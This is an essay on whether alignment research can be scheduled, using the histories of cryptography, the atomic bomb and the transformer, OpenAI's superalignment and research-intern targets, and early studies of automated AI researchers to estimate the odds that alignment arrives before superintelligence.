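Cryptography is the closest of the three to alignment. Windows on Theory dates the end of its alchemical period to the work of Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Bellaso's cipher shifts each letter of a message by an amount that depends on a keyword, and many people thought it unbreakable. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general method of breaking it. He looked for repeated groups of letters, because the distances between them often reveal the keyword's length. Until then, users could say only that they knew of nobody who had read their messages, which is weak evidence of security because a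 successful codebreaker has good reason to keep quiet.

Shannon proved that one kind of cipher cannot be broken if the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key while others listened to everything they sent. James Ellis of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ had a closely related idea by 1970, and his colleagues soon found ways to carry it out, but the agency kept this secret until 1997. Two independent discoveries within about six years fit Merton's view that such ideas become likely once the necessary knowledge is in place. Anyone relying on the published record in 1975 would have wrongly concluded that nobody had yet had the idea.

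*There is no royal road to alignment*, a LessWrong essay by a philosopher of science, suggests that solving a problem before it appears, as alignment researchers seem to have to do, may look less strange to them when compared with the history of science. Cryptography supports this suggestion, because cipher designers have to prepare for attacks that nobody has made yet. But they took centuries to learn how, and they had many broken ciphers to learn from.

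The same essay recommends speeding up research by doing more empirical work, building more models and testing them. It also claims that theory has come first in most of science, and that work without theory is engineering. This claim is hard to reconcile with the history of the steam engine, which engineers had been building for a century before Carnot developed a theory to explain it. But the advice does not depend on the claim, and it fits the history of gases well.

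The three fields in the table are a biased sample because all of them eventually got a theory. Fields that never matured have no second date, so they don't appear in such lists. Astrology, for example, has been practiced for more than two thousand years without maturing. Averaging only the successes therefore underestimates how long a field can expect to wait for a theory.

Counting only the fields that succeeded can lead to a large underestimate of the wait for a breakthrough. Suppose that five fields matured after an average of 60 years, while five others have gone 200 years without maturing. The successes alone give an average wait of 60 years. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, the right estimate is the total waiting time across all ten fields divided by the number of breakthroughs, which is (300 + 1,000) / 5, or 260 years. Even this is too optimistic for a field like astrology,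 where there was probably nothing to find.

### The atomic bomb

People who want a crash programme for AI safety often point to the Manhattan Project. The American army set up its Manhattan District in August 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, just under three years later. The project spent about $2 billion and had thousands of scientists and engineers working towards that one goal.

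But the physicists already had the key concept. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up more nuclei. He did not know which element would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a fairly small amount of one rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb.

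The Manhattan Project still had to solve very hard problems, including one nobody had expected. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors releases too many stray neutrons for the simplest design, in which one piece of metal is fired into another. They reorganised the laboratory around a design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and had it working in about a year. So a large programme can overcome surprises when the underlying theory is sound.

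A government that ordered an atomic bomb in 1931 would have failed even if it had hired every physicist in Europe, because nobody would have known what to build. James Chadwick did not discover the neutron until 1932. Whether the Manhattan Project is a good model for alignment therefore depends on whether researchers already have their equivalent of fission. According to the Bayesian Investor review, they probably have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, in which case a crash programme makes sense. Soares thinks they are still missing something fundamental, which would put them closer to the position of physicists in 1931.

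### Where the transformer came from

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design used in most of today's language models. They were working mainly on translation. The networks then in use read a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before.

Part of the solution already existed. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had given a translation network a mechanism called attention, which let the network draw on any part of the original sentence while producing each new word. The Google group kept attention and removed the word-by-word reading.

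To process a word, a transformer scores the relevance of each word it can look at. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total to get shares that add up to 1. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the network mixes information from the three words in those proportions. During training it can do this for every word in a sentence at once. That suits graphics processors, which engineers had developed largely for video games. The Google group trained its larger network on eight of these chips in three and a half days, and the network beat the best published results for translation from English to German.

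The development of the transformer resembles the history of gas chemistry in some ways. The researchers had a definite problem, somebody else's unfinished idea, and equipment that others had developed for another purpose. Google had not asked them for a general-purpose chatbot, and no manager could have scheduled the transformer in 2013. But the company was paying many capable people to improve translation and had plenty of chips for them to use, which surely made some advance more likely.

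The transformer is also better described as an improved technique than as a conceptual breakthrough in the sense used here. It changed what people could build, and eventually which projects they thought worth trying, but it did not explain why large networks work or how to predict what they will do.

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from a few such ideas. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. It also found that growth in computing power contributed more to performance than better methods did. An average halving time makes progress in methods look steady, as if it came from many small improvements.

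*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on that impression. Earlier estimates implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with computing power. They extrapolated this from small experiments, so the exact split is uncertain.

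The smooth trend in efficiency may partly reflect one idea from 2017, the transformer, whose value grew as companies built larger models. Someone who extends the trend for another ten years may be unknowingly assuming that another idea as good will turn up. Popper's warning about trends applies here, because the trend could slow if no such idea comes.

### OpenAI's dated targets

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use a great deal of computing power to scale up that research. OpenAI called the goal very ambitious and said success was not guaranteed.

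The team's best-known result came that December. Collin Burns, whose earlier work had impressed Guzey, and his colleagues wanted to know how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people and trained GPT-4 on its answers, which contained many mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the weak model, and with an extra adjustment it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers could score the experiment because they knew the right answers, which people supervising a superintelligence might not.

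Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, about ten months into the four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the share it was promised.

The episode is poor evidence that alignment cannot be scheduled, because the team ended before its effort could be properly tested. It does show that a company can drop a deadline for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the science. The original four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027.

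OpenAI had more success with a target for capability. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

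OpenAI set this test and graded its own result, and "intern" is a loose term. Even so, the company named a month almost a year in advance and had a result to present when that month came. This is reasonable evidence that AI companies can schedule some improvements in capability. They have a method that keeps producing gains, and they can measure those gains along the way. The 2023 target had no such method behind it, and there is no agreed test for whether the core problems of alignment are solved.

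### Whether AI systems can speed up the search

Automated research could raise the odds by adding far more labor than any company could hire. A lab that runs thousands of capable AI researchers might reach the tenfold rate in the model above, or exceed it. This was the hope behind OpenAI's 2023 plan.

But Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory has to come before superintelligence, so the relative speed of the two matters more than the speed of alignment research alone. Suppose that alignment needs one breakthrough with an average wait of 50 years, and that superintelligence arrives after an average wait of 20. If both arrive at constant rates, the chance that alignment comes first is:

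(1/50) / (1/50 + 1/20) = 29 per cent

If automated research makes both alignment work and work on more powerful AI ten times faster, the chance is still 29 per cent, and everything happens sooner. If it speeds up only alignment work tenfold, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Automated research therefore helps most if companies direct it towards alignment, or if AI systems turn out to be better at alignment than at making more powerful AI, though Soares expects them to be worse at alignment.

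Two studies from the summer of 2026 give early evidence about what automated researchers can do. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July, describes two case studies in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

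These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. A researcher trying to mitigate an alignment failure already knows what the failure is and, given a good measure of how often it happens, can try one remedy after another and keep whichever works best. Leblanc could develop his soda process this way, and AI systems that can run many trials quickly should be good at this kind of search. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer to an open question, which was apparently harder than carrying out the experiments.

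Chen and colleagues offer the more direct evidence about alignment, and ten failures is a better sample than two papers. Their result is a reason to expect progress on faults that people have already noticed. The rejections are harder to interpret, because the judges had worked on the same questions and might have favoured their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. Two cases are too few to conclude that AI agents cannot do open-ended research.

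Neither study tests for a conceptual breakthrough. In both, people chose the problem and described it in terms they already had. An agent could do either kind of task perfectly without questioning those terms, just as a chemist in 1760 could be very good at turning calx back into metal without doubting that the charcoal supplied phlogiston.

It would also be hard to know when an automated researcher had missed something. Suppose van Helmont had asked an AI to review his willow experiment. If it had suggested that the tree might be taking something from the air, he could have looked for a way to check. But he would have had no way to check a report that nothing was missing, and he would probably have believed it because he thought so too. Developers can reward an AI for finding flaws that people can confirm, but this does not show how many flaws it still overlooks.

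The useful rate of discovery falls when people fail to recognise good ideas. In the earlier example, a field that needed three breakthroughs in sequence had a 76 per cent chance of getting them within 20 years at the faster rate. If people recognise only half of the good ideas, and have to wait for another opportunity each time they miss one, that chance drops to 32 per cent. Faster AI researchers would not remove this problem if they also produced many more convincing bad ideas, because people would have to sort through those too.

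A better test would be to withhold a known breakthrough from an AI and see whether it can find it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers could try the same with chemical writings from before 1772. That test would be harder in one respect, because the texts would not contain the measurements Lavoisier later made, so a good system would have to notice that nobody had weighed the air and ask someone to do it.
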